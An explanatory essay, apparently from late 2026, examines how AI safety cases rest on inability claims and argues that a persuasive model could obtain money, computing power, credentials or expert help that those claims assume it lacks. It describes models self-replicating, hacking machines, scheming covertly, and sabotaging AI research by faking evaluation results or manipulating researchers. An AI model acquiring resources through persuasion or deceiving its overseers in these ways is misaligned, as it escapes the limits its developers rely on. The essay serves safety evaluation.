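# Persuasion and the resources that AI inability claims assume a model lacks

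## What an AI inability claim is

Before releasing an advanced AI model, companies try to work out whether it could cause a catastrophe, such as an engineered epidemic or a cyberattack on a national power grid. They often base their reassurance on an inability claim, which is a claim that the model could not cause a given harm even if it tried and nobody stopped it. Suppose a developer makes this claim about a model and biological weapons, partly because the model has no money and no laboratory. The developer then gives the model an email account for office work. The model asks a rich donor for funds and the head of a small research institute for the use of a laboratory, and both agree. The model is no more intelligent than it was when it was assessed, but the developer can no longer cite its lack of money and a laboratory to support the claim.

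The case is invented, and it leaves open the most important questions, whether real people would agree and whether the developer's tests depended on the model lacking money. Judging either requires knowing how developers argue that a model is safe.

### Safety cases

An inability claim is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a stated setting. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and engineers have since adopted them for cars, hospitals and high-rise buildings.

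Two papers from 2024 applied the method to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out the kinds of argument a developer could use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) says the finished document should contain an objective, arguments that the system meets it, evidence for those arguments, and a scope within which all of this holds. Reviewers presume the system unsafe until the developer convinces them otherwise. Much later work builds on these two papers. According to Feakins and colleagues, two international reports on AI safety, the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, both draw on them to define a safety case, and researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute based a template for arguing inability in cyberattacks directly on the components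 that Clymer and colleagues had proposed.

The word "unlikely" covers a wide range of probabilities. Clymer and colleagues give 0.1% over the deployment period as an example of an acceptable probability of catastrophe, which might mean thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. The sample objective in Buhl and colleagues is a probability below one in ten million per year of an event that kills at least a thousand people. Both numbers are only illustrations, but for a one-year deployment they differ by a factor of ten thousand. A weakness in the argument that hardly matters at the first threshold could invalidate it at the second.

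Clymer and colleagues distinguish four kinds of argument that a developer can make in a safety case. An inability argument is that the model could not cause a catastrophe in any realistic setting. A control argument is that the model could not do so given the developer's monitoring and other restrictions. A trustworthiness argument is that the model could do so but will not, because it behaves as intended across a wide variety of circumstances. A deference argument, for systems too advanced for humans to judge, is that credible AI advisers vouch for the model.

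"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" illustrates four kinds of safety argument with a robber and a diamond. The robber will not steal the diamond if the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control), or is not someone who steals (trustworthiness). The owner may also believe the diamond is secure because the head of the security firm says so (deference). The infant is an unfortunate example of inability, because although an infant cannot walk over to the diamond, infants obtain nearly everything they need by getting adults to bring it to them.

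### The six steps of an inability argument

The standard structure in Clymer and colleagues has six parts, and the argument needs all of them.

1. A red team, a group of people whose job is to think like an attacker, lists strategies by which users or the model itself could bring about the harm if the model were under no restrictions at all, as it would be if the developer published it for anyone to download.
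2. The red team designs proxy tasks. These are safe exercises, chosen so that a model that fails the exercise could not carry out the strategy either. Testing directly whether a model can build a weapon would be dangerous, so evaluators might instead check whether it gets more than half the answers right on a set of questions about weapon development.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after fine-tuning, which is further training, here on demonstrations by people who can do the tasks. The extra training is there to catch a model that has the skill but does not show it, whether because nobody prompted it well or because it is holding back on purpose.
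4. Fine-tuning reliably elicits whatever ability the model has. This can fail in several ways: the demonstrations may teach one method when the model could succeed by another, there may be too few of them, the training may go wrong for technical reasons, and a sufficiently advanced model might resist it.
5. The model stays unable throughout the deployment window, the period that the safety case covers, even though it may learn and others may modify it. A model that could not help with a weapon at release might, after training on hundreds of conversations with biology professors, infer steps it had been missing.
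6. The red team is about as good as users and the model at finding strategies. It will certainly miss some. Developers can compensate by showing a margin of safety, that is, by showing that the model fails much easier versions of the task as well.

Clymer and colleagues define inability strictly. The model must remain harmless even when it runs on unmonitored servers with substantial computing power, so a developer can't rely on the model lacking resources. An inability claim that meets this standard already assumes the model has one of the things it might obtain through persuasion.

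An assumption about resources can enter an inability argument when people turn strategies into tasks, even if the argument's official definition rules that assumption out. One of the examples in Clymer and colleagues is a model that survives and copies itself on the internet, at a profit, until it has built up significant financial resources. The proxy task they pair with it is setting up an account on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can begin to earn money, but a poor test of whether anyone would give it money. A red team that thought only of earning would report an inability that covers only earning. Clymer and colleagues offer the example as an illustration and did not mean their table to include every threat. They also expect developers to assess the likely resources of malicious users, and to evaluate how well the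 model itself can plan, before claiming that the red team has kept up.

Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, make the more basic criticism that safety cases for AI rely too heavily on the developer having looked for dangerous behaviour at the end of development and not found it. An aircraft is safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, and not crashing in tests is only part of the evidence for its safety. The criticism applies especially to inability arguments, because a model's failure on a proxy task is evidence from this kind of late testing.

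### One claim for each kind of harm

A developer cannot directly test the claim that a model "won't cause a catastrophe." Clymer and colleagues therefore have developers break it into claims about concrete outcomes, such as that the model will not develop weapons of mass destruction and that its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) will not leave the developer's servers.

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case based on inability for a model that anyone can use through a free online account. The top claim is that the model does not pose unacceptable risk, because it could not cause serious harm even if it attempted to. They divide this claim into capability red lines, which are levels of dangerous ability that the model must not reach, and the developer supplies evidence that the model stays below each one. The sample scope includes a buffer for a year of improvement in prompting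 techniques and in the software that people build around the model, after which the developer has to write a new case. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim that a case of this kind would be sufficient, even for near-term systems.

Developers organise their own assessments similarly. OpenAI's (2026) governance framework, published in May, covers cyber offence, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. Google's list, as the blogger thezvi reports in *Gemini 4 Argon*, covers CBRN, cybersecurity, manipulation, and machine learning research together with misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend).

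Dividing the work like this makes sense because someone who can judge a virology test usually cannot judge a test of network intrusion, and separate claims are easier to check and correct. But concluding that a model is safe because it crosses none of the red lines requires that the list of red lines be complete and that each line be in the right place. Buhl and colleagues call the choice of capabilities and thresholds a core challenge. The conclusion also requires that an ability that looks tolerable in one domain not invalidate the claim in another. Both companies list manipulation as one danger among others. The lists alone don't show whether the people who test a model's biology skills ever learn how it did on manipulation.

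Feakins and colleagues object to splitting safety cases into separate components, because the value of a safety case lies in evaluating a system as a whole. They mean stages of development, such as a separate case for the first phase of training, but the objection also applies fairly easily to domains of harm. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, offers another way to see the difficulty. Safety engineers first draw a boundary around the system, with the parts the designer controls inside and the environment outside, and then argue that the system is safe under particular environmental conditions. In the invented case above, the donor and the head of the institute belong to the environment. If the engineers had assumed, as a fixed condition, that nobody in the environment would fund the model, the model itself could have changed that condition.

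### How far developers rely on inability in late 2026

Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to rely on inability claims, and to rely on them less as models crossed dangerous thresholds. Clymer and colleagues rated dangerous capability tests strong on practicality and on the evidence they could provide, but weak on scalability, because a model able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the abilities the tests look for. Two years later, developers have partly moved away from relying on inability claims.

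In June 2026, Anthropic treated its model Claude Mythos 5 as having capabilities relevant to making known chemical and biological weapons, so it could not make an inability claim at that level. It did make inability claims about the same model in other areas, judging that it did not cross the threshold for novel weapons and that it remained well below the company's human engineers at AI research and development. Google has moved further away from inability claims with Gemini 4 Argon. In a passage that thezvi quotes, the company writes that it "cannot rule out" that the model, without safeguards, is approaching significant thresholds for cyberattacks and for biological information, and it points to the safeguards it has added.

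The argument about models acting against their developers' intentions combines an inability claim with other claims. In its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic first claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which is in substance an inability claim. It later claims that the expected harm from known misalignment is low and that mitigation would probably prevent various catastrophic outcomes. Anthropic acknowledges in the limitations section that models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes.

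The remaining inability claims can be hard to support. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, reviewed the discussion of automated research in Anthropic's earlier report, from February 2026, and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model, which METR thought showed little about the overall level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size, the granularity of its questions and its framing, and added that it had found in its own earlier research that calibrated answers to such surveys are difficult to get.

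The wording of a threshold can matter as much as the evidence. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi objects that the August version of the threshold for novel biological weapons has narrowed to whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise, excluding other routes. A model that persuaded a human expert to help would not have substituted for anyone, but the phrase alone does not settle whether such a model would cross the threshold, and two careful assessors could read it differently.

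In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described complete safety cases, with every claim argued to the standard of aviation or nuclear power, as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged how difficult that standard is to reach for AI. So the inability claims that developers make today mostly belong to partial safety arguments. These arguments no longer rely entirely on inability claims, but they still rely on them in part at the most severe thresholds, where a mistake would do the most harm.

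### What counts as persuasion

Persuasion here means getting people to give, do or support something through argument, appeal or built-up trust, whether honestly or deceptively. A truthful grant application and a fraudulent charity appeal both count, because either could bring in money that an inability claim assumes the model lacks. The term is broader than the "harmful manipulation" in developers' lists, which on an ordinary reading would leave out a model that openly asks for help and gets it.

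Persuasion differs from three other ways of obtaining things. Payment gives people something in exchange, so a model with no money cannot start with it. Coercion uses threats. Technical intrusion takes the thing without anybody deciding to hand it over, for example through a software flaw. The distinction matters mainly because each method meets a different obstacle. An empty account stops payment and good security software stops many intrusions, but persuasion is limited mostly by the judgement of the person being persuaded, along with any rules that person's employer or bank enforces. A model's failure at hacking tasks is therefore weak evidence about whether people would lend it their passwords.

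Real episodes will mix persuasion with other means, such as payment and intrusion, and persuasion may supply what the other means require. If a donor funds a model and the model uses the money to hire a contractor, the model got the money by persuasion and the contractor's work by payment. If a model lies about who it is and an employee tells it a password, the model got the password by persuasion, but logging in with it is intrusion.

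Persuasion also requires some channel to other people. Evaluators use the word "affordance" for something a model's surroundings allow it to do, such as sending email, spending money or running code. A developer can withhold most affordances, but it is harder to keep a chatbot from talking to people, because it is made to talk to its users.

### The argument

A resource here is something outside the model that a harmful plan needs: money, computing power, credentials, labour or trusted relationships. The worry about inability claims and persuasion reduces to four propositions, each controversial.

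1. Many inability claims hold resources fixed. The model fails, and it fails partly because it has no money, credentials or contacts. A developer can reply that a proper inability claim already allows for substantial computing power, and that evaluators can run resource-granted tests, which hand the model what it lacks, in place of resource-withheld tests, in which the lack helps to bring about the failure.
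2. Persuasion can supply those resources. A sceptic may accept that people will do small favours for a chatbot and still doubt that anyone would give one a laboratory.
3. So the claims can fail together, because a model that has talked its way to money has money for every plan at once. Yet money helps only where money was the obstacle. If a model also lacks the technical skill that one of the plans demands, the claim about that plan survives, unless the model can win over somebody who has the skill.
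4. So developers should assess the claims together. Even a person who is convinced of everything up to this point may prefer a cheaper remedy, which is to give the model generous resources in every test and go on judging each claim separately.

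## Which resources the claims assume are missing

"The model cannot do this" can mean that the model lacks the skill, or that it has the skill but lacks something it needs to use it, such as money or a password. Telling the two cases apart requires looking at what evaluators gave the model when they tested it.

### Capabilities a model has and capabilities it can reach

In *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing*, Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, define a system's affordances as the resources and opportunities in its environment that let it influence the world. These include the number of people it interacts with, so releasing a model to the public enlarges its affordances even if its abilities stay the same. The paper then distinguishes three sets of capabilities.

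- Absolute capabilities are everything the system could do given any hypothetical set of affordances.
- Contextual capabilities are what it could do right now, with the affordances it currently has.
- Reachable capabilities are the contextual ones plus whatever becomes possible through affordances that the system could eventually obtain from where it is now.

One of their examples involves GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. GPT-4 may be unable to add two six-digit numbers, in which case this addition is not among its contextual capabilities. If GPT-4 can browse the web, it can find an online calculator and get the right answer, so the addition is among its reachable capabilities. The addition is also among its absolute capabilities, with or without a browser, because GPT-4 would succeed given some set of affordances, such as one that includes a calculator.

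Now suppose that the model lacks a rented server and has an email account instead of a browser. It knows how to run the server but can't pay for it. Running a server is then an absolute capability but not a contextual one. It is reachable if someone who gets the model's email would pay. Unlike a calculator that works for every visitor, a person can refuse, so an assessor can usually only estimate the probability that someone would pay. That probability depends on how persuasive the model is, which a test of server administration does not measure.

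The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) classifies some of the same resources differently, separating a system's access from its permissions. Access includes internet connectivity and personalised conversations through a chatbot. Permissions include the authority to start financial transactions and open accounts online. A persuasive model might get permissions through conversation. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) recommends that anyone granting an affordance take this into account, because advanced future systems might manipulate poorly informed users into granting more.

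Sharkey and colleagues recommend that auditors examine any decision to expand a system's affordances. This works when the developer makes the decision. But if a user pays for a server because the model asked, the developer has made no decision for an auditor to examine.

### Tests that grant a resource and tests that withhold it

To test whether a model can run a server, evaluators may leave it to find one by itself. The model will probably fail, partly because it has no money. This is a resource-withheld test, and it measures contextual capabilities. In a resource-granted test, evaluators give the model a server and see whether it still fails. This comes closer to measuring absolute capabilities, and a failure is much better evidence of inability.

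A test counts as resource-withheld only if the missing resource contributed to the model's failure. For example, having money would not help a model that gets a chemistry question wrong, unless it could pay a chemist for the answer. The surest way to find out whether the missing resource contributed is to run the test again with it supplied.

The strict standard in Clymer and colleagues clearly grants the model substantial computing power, since the model must fail even when it has this on unmonitored servers. The proxy tasks can still leave out other resources, as they left out gifts of money in the online account example. Another example, in which a model steals the weights of more powerful models, leaves out credentials. The model's strategy is to break into the laboratory's servers through the network, and the proxy task is to identify weaknesses in login systems from a list of relevant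 information. A developer who relies on this task alone assumes that no employee with a valid login would help the model.

In their framework, Clymer and colleagues want developers to justify their claims about the deployment setting, for example that the weights are secure from human actors, before assessing any particular system. A developer who assumes that nobody with a login will lend it to the model could state and defend that assumption at this step.

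Some developers may prefer to rely on missing affordances. In *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming*, Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) discuss safety cases for models that covertly pursue goals their developers did not intend. They say a claim that a model is unable to cause harm can be absolute or limited to one setting. Their example is a model with superhuman powers of persuasion that is used only as a classifier, sorting inputs into categories, with no space to write out its reasoning. They say it could not use its persuasive powers there, which seems right, since people would read only its labels.

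Most commercial models do not work like this. In a footnote, Balesni and colleagues warn that arguing from missing affordances becomes difficult as systems grow more autonomous, because a highly autonomous system could gain affordances its deployer never intended. They support the warning with earlier literature, including Sharkey and colleagues, and no experiment. The footnote doesn't mention persuasion, although elsewhere they list a model winning over politicians or executives as a threat. The footnote is a reason to check for hidden assumptions about affordances, but by itself it doesn't establish that any model has gained an affordance in this way.

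An assumption that a model lacks a resource can become false without any persuasion. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, finds that people increasingly entrust AI agents with high-stakes activities such as transferring assets. If a safety case assumes that the model cannot move money, that assumption becomes false for any customer who connects a payment account.

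### Self-replication

To replicate itself, a model must obtain a machine to run the copy on. RepliBench (2025), a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, tests models on separate tasks that a replicating model would have to manage. The institute reports that success rates on its self-replication evaluations rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025, but that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. BABL AI's *UK Report Warns Frontier AI Capabilities Are Advancing Faster Than Safety Safeguards* lists obtaining computing resources and passing identity checks among the tasks on which models have improved.

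In tasks like these, the model has to get the resource in a controlled environment, which is closer to what a real replicating model would face than a test that grants or withholds the resource. But an identity check measures only whether the model can get past it. Someone with a verified account could lend it to the model, which would then not face the check. A developer can therefore cite failure on the identity checks as evidence that the model cannot open an account by itself, which is a weaker claim than that it cannot get access to one.

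Success on the separate tasks also differs from success at the whole plan. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of properties that could lead to humans losing control of AI. Three of them independently scored how well each study measured the property, how fully it covered it, and whether its results would carry over to the real world. They rate RepliBench as weak evidence against autonomous replication, and a study by Pan and colleagues, which used fewer but more integrated scenarios, as weak evidence for it. With only these two studies, they call autonomous replication "speculative", which describes the state of the evidence, not how likely replication is. The models in both studies date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the ratings are a poor guide to the strongest models of late 2026.

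More important for inability claims, they point out that neither study shows a model replicating without human help through a realistic chain of obstacles, such as acquiring resources, evading detection and scaling up its computing power. A model can average 60% across separate tasks and still almost always fail the whole chain if one step is nearly impossible for it. The identity check might be such a step, and a helpful person could easily complete it for the model.

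Newer tests cover more of the plan. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports that open-weight models, which anyone can download, can already break into a machine and copy themselves onto it when the target is simple. Frontier models did so at substantially higher rates. In this test the model gets its computing power by breaking in, so it does not need money to pay for it. The paper adds that a frontier model acting by itself would first have to steal or recreate its own weights, and that running the most capable models may require specialised infrastructure and substantially more hardware. For small models and badly defended machines, a developer can therefore no longer rely on the lack of computing power. For the largest models a developer can still partly rely on it, but the strength of that argument depends on whether someone might provide the hardware.

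*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which evaluators deliberately vary scarcity. In an earlier version, an agent could keep its services available by scaling them up in place. In the new version, an automated process periodically shrinks the services to reclaim resources, and the evaluators observe whether the agent replicates itself under that pressure. This helps separate what a model does with ample resources from what it does with few. The agent can't persuade the automated process to stop, so the result bears on its technical response to scarcity.

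### Cyberattacks and threat-actor tiers

Inability claims about cyberattacks mostly concern a human attacker whom the model helps. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) contains the cyber template mentioned in the previous section. Its worked example is the claim that a model does not uplift a technical non-expert in finding and exploiting software flaws in critical national infrastructure, such as energy or water supply. Here, a model "uplifts" an attacker if, with its help, the attacker can perform like one from a higher tier.

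The template defines its seven tiers partly by resources. A non-technical novice, a technical non-expert, a cybersecurity apprentice with one to three years of experience, and a practitioner with three to ten years each have a budget of up to $1,000. A moderately resourced nation state spends up to $1–10 million on an operation and takes several months. A well-resourced one spends up to $10 million to $1 billion and takes years.

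The four tiers from novice to practitioner all have the same budget, so they differ mainly in skill and tools. Suppose a model helps a technical non-expert write to investors, and they give him $200,000. He now has two hundred times his tier's budget and a fifth of the smallest sum the template gives for a nation state, so he no longer fits any tier. He could perhaps hire practitioners with that money, and he would then arguably meet the template's definition of uplift, because he could carry out attacks like somebody from a higher tier. The tests wouldn't detect this uplift, because evaluators would be scoring how well he finds and exploits flaws with the model's help, and his own skill has not changed.

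Evaluators fix resources in this way to measure how much the model adds. They compare people who have the model with people who don't, and the comparison is only informative if both groups have the same budget, much as in any controlled experiment. The result can mislead when a developer treats it as a statement about what real attackers could do with the model, because outside the experiment the model may change the budget.

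The tiers also omit credentials and trusted contacts. The template's example of a non-technical novice, the bottom tier, is a disgruntled worker. At a power company, such a worker may have a staff pass and a working password that a government's hackers on the outside would want. The definitions rank attackers by experience, money, time and tools, so this access doesn't raise the worker's tier.

The proxy tasks in the worked example also don't involve anybody who could give a password away. They are capture-the-flag exercises, in which the person or model being tested has to find a random string hidden in a target system. These are easy to score, and evaluators can make them as hard as they like. Goemans and colleagues do list spear phishing, which uses personalised messages to manipulate people into revealing sensitive information, as a separate route to harm, so a developer who filled in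 the whole template could test persuasion as a method of attack. But the template covers models that assist human attackers, and Goemans and colleagues leave models acting by themselves to further research. It therefore doesn't cover a model that raises money or collects passwords without a human attacker.

Computing power is a partial exception. Goemans and colleagues define a realistic test setting as one that includes the affordances people may really have when using the model, such as a computing budget and internet access. So the template includes some computing power, and the evaluators have to choose how much.

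A lack of skill supports less of the inability argument than it used to. On the UK AI Security Institute's cyber tasks, models in 2025 completed apprentice-level tasks half the time on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024. The Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) reports that the length of the tasks models can complete without help has been doubling every few months. The Institute calls its suite "narrow", so the trend may not hold for everything that an attack requires. Where it does hold, a developer arguing inability has to rely more on what the attacker lacks besides skill.

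### Chemical and biological weapons

The same shift has gone further in chemistry and biology. The UK AI Security Institute tested models on two sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each. Specialists with PhDs or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry. Models first matched the specialists in 2024 and now beat them by up to 60%. In a separate study, people without a scientific background tried to write a laboratory protocol (step-by-step instructions for an experiment). The odds of writing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high for those who used frontier models as for those who had only the internet (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9).

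None of these tests required anyone to obtain materials or a laboratory. The protocol tasks end when the protocol is written. The Institute confirmed in a real laboratory that some of the AI-written protocols worked, but no model or novice had to find that laboratory. The tests provide a good deal of evidence about knowledge, but they don't measure whether an attacker could obtain materials, equipment or hands-on skill. A developer who argues that lacking these would stop an attack needs other evidence.

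The Institute also ran a test that does grant resources. It asked models to design plasmids, which are circular pieces of DNA used in genetic engineering, and gave them web search and specialist software. The models could find the right sequences in online databases but struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Since they struggled even with these tools, more software or money would not obviously have helped, but a willing biologist might have corrected the order. Even a well-designed test that grants resources shows only what a model can do with those particular resources.

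Terrorists, or a model acting alone, may still be unable to get hold of a laboratory, since suppliers and institutes have rules and many people would refuse to help. But this is a claim about people and institutions, so the evidence for it would come from studying them rather than from testing the model on biology questions. As models pass more of the knowledge tests, the inability argument depends increasingly on this claim, which in many cases nobody has tested.

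### AI research

In AI research, a model may already have resources that inability claims in other domains assume it lacks. A developer who uses a model to help build its successors gives it computing power, access to code and contact with research staff. The worry is that such a model could speed up AI development so much that no one could keep track of it.

The UK AI Security Institute tests how well models autonomously carry out simplified versions of AI research and development. It also measures their success rate on software tasks that would take a human expert at least an hour, which rose from under 5% in late 2023 to over 40% by mid-2025. In the software tasks, someone has already decided what needs doing. In a real research programme, people also have to choose the problems, allocate the computing budget and agree to act on the results. Tests of autonomous work leave out the other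 researchers, whom a persuasive model would have to win over.

Balesni and colleagues describe a capability of this kind, which they call sabotage of AI research. It includes manipulating a researcher's decisions about safety protocols, convincingly faking evaluation results, and omitting negative findings from a safety report. A model needs its colleagues' trust to do these things, and one that has been producing good work for months probably has it. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below the company's human engineers. That comparison of skill is relevant if the worry is that a model will do the research by itself, but less relevant if the worry is that engineers will adopt a bad plan because the model argued well for it.

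### What the tests supplied

The table sets out, for five of these claims and tests, which resources stayed fixed and whether the evaluators supplied them.

| Domain | Claim or test | Resources held fixed | Did the evaluators supply them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Simplified tasks of the UK AI Security Institute, including identity checks | Computing power, a verified account | No. The model has to obtain them itself, in a controlled environment |
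| Self-replication | *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* | Hardware for running the copy | In part. There are simple machines to break into, but a frontier model may need specialised hardware |
| Cyberattacks | The claim in Goemans and colleagues that a model does not uplift a technical non-expert | A budget of up to $1,000, several weeks, no insider's credentials | In part. The template allows a realistic computing budget and internet access, but no extra money or credentials |
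| Chemical and biological weapons | Question, protocol and DNA-design tests of the UK AI Security Institute | Materials, a laboratory, skilled hands | In part. Models got software and web search for the DNA design, but nobody had to obtain materials |
| AI research | Simplified research tasks of the UK AI Security Institute | The cooperation of other researchers | No. The models work autonomously |

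The inability claims in these examples do hold resources fixed, but it does not follow that models fail because they lack those resources. In the DNA-design test the model lacked skill, and the cyber template holds resources fixed to isolate skill. Holding resources fixed matters most for claims about self-replication by the largest models, where hardware is an obstacle, and about biological attacks, where models are already starting to pass the tests of knowledge.

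### Does the strict definition already grant everything?

A defender of inability claims can object that this criticism applies only to a weak version of the argument. The strict standard covers a model that anyone can download, and some users would be rich or have laboratories, passwords and loyal colleagues. A malicious user could give the model whatever it might persuade a stranger to give. If the claim holds even for the most dangerous of these users, it already covers anything the model could gain through persuasion.

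I think this objection partly answers the worry. If evaluators give a model $10 million in a test and it still fails, then persuading someone to give it $10 million would not have changed the outcome. But this only applies to tests that use resources on that scale. A case that assumes an attacker with $1,000 does not cover a model that could raise a hundred times as much.

Evaluators also can't grant a model every resource. If they supplied a government's whole weapons programme and a staff of willing experts, the harm would be possible whatever the model could do, and they would learn nothing about the model from the test. Clymer and colleagues' definition of causation points to the same problem, since it counts a catastrophe as caused by AI only if it would have been unlikely without the direct involvement of AI systems. Absolute capabilities, as Sharkey and colleagues use the term, are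 too generous for the same reason, because a model that can write an email could do nearly anything if the recipients were willing enough to help.

Every usable inability claim has to assume a limit, somewhere between nothing and everything, on the resources the model or its users could obtain. A developer who sets the limit at $1,000 is assuming that nobody will get much more. The strict definition leaves the choice of limit to the red team. A persuasive model makes the assumption more likely to be wrong, and a developer could respond by raising the limit or by giving reasons why the model would not exceed it.

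### Credentials and colleagues are harder to grant

Evaluators can fairly easily raise the limit on money and computing power, because a dollar buys the same things and a server runs the same programs whether an evaluator or a donor pays. Using real money in a test has some costs and risks, but evaluators can cap the amount and watch how the model spends it.

Credentials are harder to test. Evaluators can build a copy of a company's network and give the model a password to it, which will show whether the model can use one. But the copy will probably lack much of what makes the real credential valuable, such as years of data, links to other companies' systems, and staff who assume that anyone who logs in with it is authorized. Evaluators also can't responsibly test a model by giving it a working login for an electricity grid.

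A trusted colleague is even harder to simulate in a test. An actor playing the colleague knows it is a test and has no job to lose. Another AI model playing the colleague may be much easier or much harder to convince than a person, and nobody can tell which without testing people. Trust also takes time to build, and an afternoon's test cannot include a six-month working relationship. Balesni and colleagues say that realistic tasks are especially hard to build when they involve humans, large systems or long periods. They expect the gap between tests and real deployments to grow as models take on more complex tasks. They add that some capabilities might become apparent only once a model interacts with millions of people.

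Uuk and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the published studies. None of the 19 they reviewed scored high on whether its results would carry over to real deployment. They argue that responsible researchers may never get such evidence for the most dangerous properties, because a realistic enough test would itself be dangerous. They warn against reading this limit on the evidence as a sign that the capability is absent.

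Evaluators can get around part of the problem by giving the model what the colleague would contribute, such as the password, the signed form or the answer to a technical question. If the model still fails, that is stronger evidence of inability than a failed attempt at persuasion, because the model got the help without convincing anyone. This works when evaluators can list the contributions in advance, but less well for an expert who reviews the model's plan every week and points out the next mistake, since nobody knows beforehand what the mistakes will be.

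To test that case, evaluators would have to pair the model with a real expert. The human uplift studies that Goemans and colleagues describe already pair people with models, but to measure how much the model helps a person with little skill. A study that used skilled participants and scored how far each pair got would give some evidence of what a model could do after persuading an expert to help. The result would probably understate the danger, because participants may be less determined than a real accomplice, as Goemans and colleagues note about uplift studies generally. The study also would not show how likely a model is to persuade the expert, which depends on what people will give a model that asks.

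## Money and computing power obtained by persuasion

Money is the easiest of the missing resources to study because it can be counted. How much people will give a model depends on how persuasive it is and whether it can get them to listen. Researchers have measured persuasiveness carefully, but most of the evidence on getting people to listen comes from a few odd episodes on the internet.

### AI against expert persuaders

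*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The researchers preregistered all four, fixing the design and main analysis before collecting any data. The UK AI Security Institute supported the work and employs several of the researchers.

In the first experiment, each participant rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy, exchanged typed messages with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated the position again. Software randomly assigned participants an AI or a human persuader, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics. A persuader's effect is the difference between their participants' final ratings and the control group's.

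Hackenburg and colleagues recruited skilled human opponents as well as random laypeople, who were ordinary online survey workers. The selected laypeople were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 people who had competed in an earlier persuasion tournament. The 56 elite debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours researching them, and the best could win £1,000. In the third experiment, the humans were professional canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The table gives the results in points on the 100-point scale.

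| Human persuaders | Number | Their effect | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The second experiment tested ways to close the gap. Forty-three of the debaters came back and spent eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of 1.0 point was too small to distinguish from chance. The AI still led them by 4.1 points in this experiment.

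The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters had averaged 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers then held the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6).

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI is more persuasive than people because it supplies more information. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed, and the number of claims closely predicted the persuasive effect across all the human and AI groups. Accuracy seemed to matter much less. Participants whose persuader made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that the persuader had lied (a correlation of 0.05). So a developer shouldn't count on people turning a model down because they notice it making things up.

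The tie does little to support an inability claim, because a model that writes at human speed still matches some of the best-trained debaters in the world, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once. However, the model's advantage at full speed may shrink in email, where a human also has time to prepare a long message. The experiment did not allow copying and pasting, so the human persuaders had to write everything live.

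### Donations to Save the Children

Earlier research had found that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated, so the fourth experiment used real money. After a chat with a median length of ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children and keep the rest. The researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6, which they instructed to explain what donations achieve, with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023.

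People who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more on average than the control group, and people who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more, hence the claim that the AI was more than three times as effective. The 14.7p gap is fairly precise (11.3p to 18.1p). The ratio is much less precise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p, and at the top of that range the AI's effect would have been less than twice as large. The AI persuaded more people to give, and those who gave also gave more.

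The experiment shows that an AI can beat professionals at raising small sums for a good cause from people who are already in a conversation with it. Several features of the design make it a poor guide to whether a model could raise money for itself:

- The researchers recruited the participants through a survey site and paid them about £12 an hour, so the AI never had to find anyone or hold the attention of someone with better things to do.
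- The £1 came from the researchers minutes earlier, and people probably part with a small windfall more easily than with their wages.
- Save the Children is a famous charity, and the money went to it. Participants never had to decide whether to trust the AI with anything.

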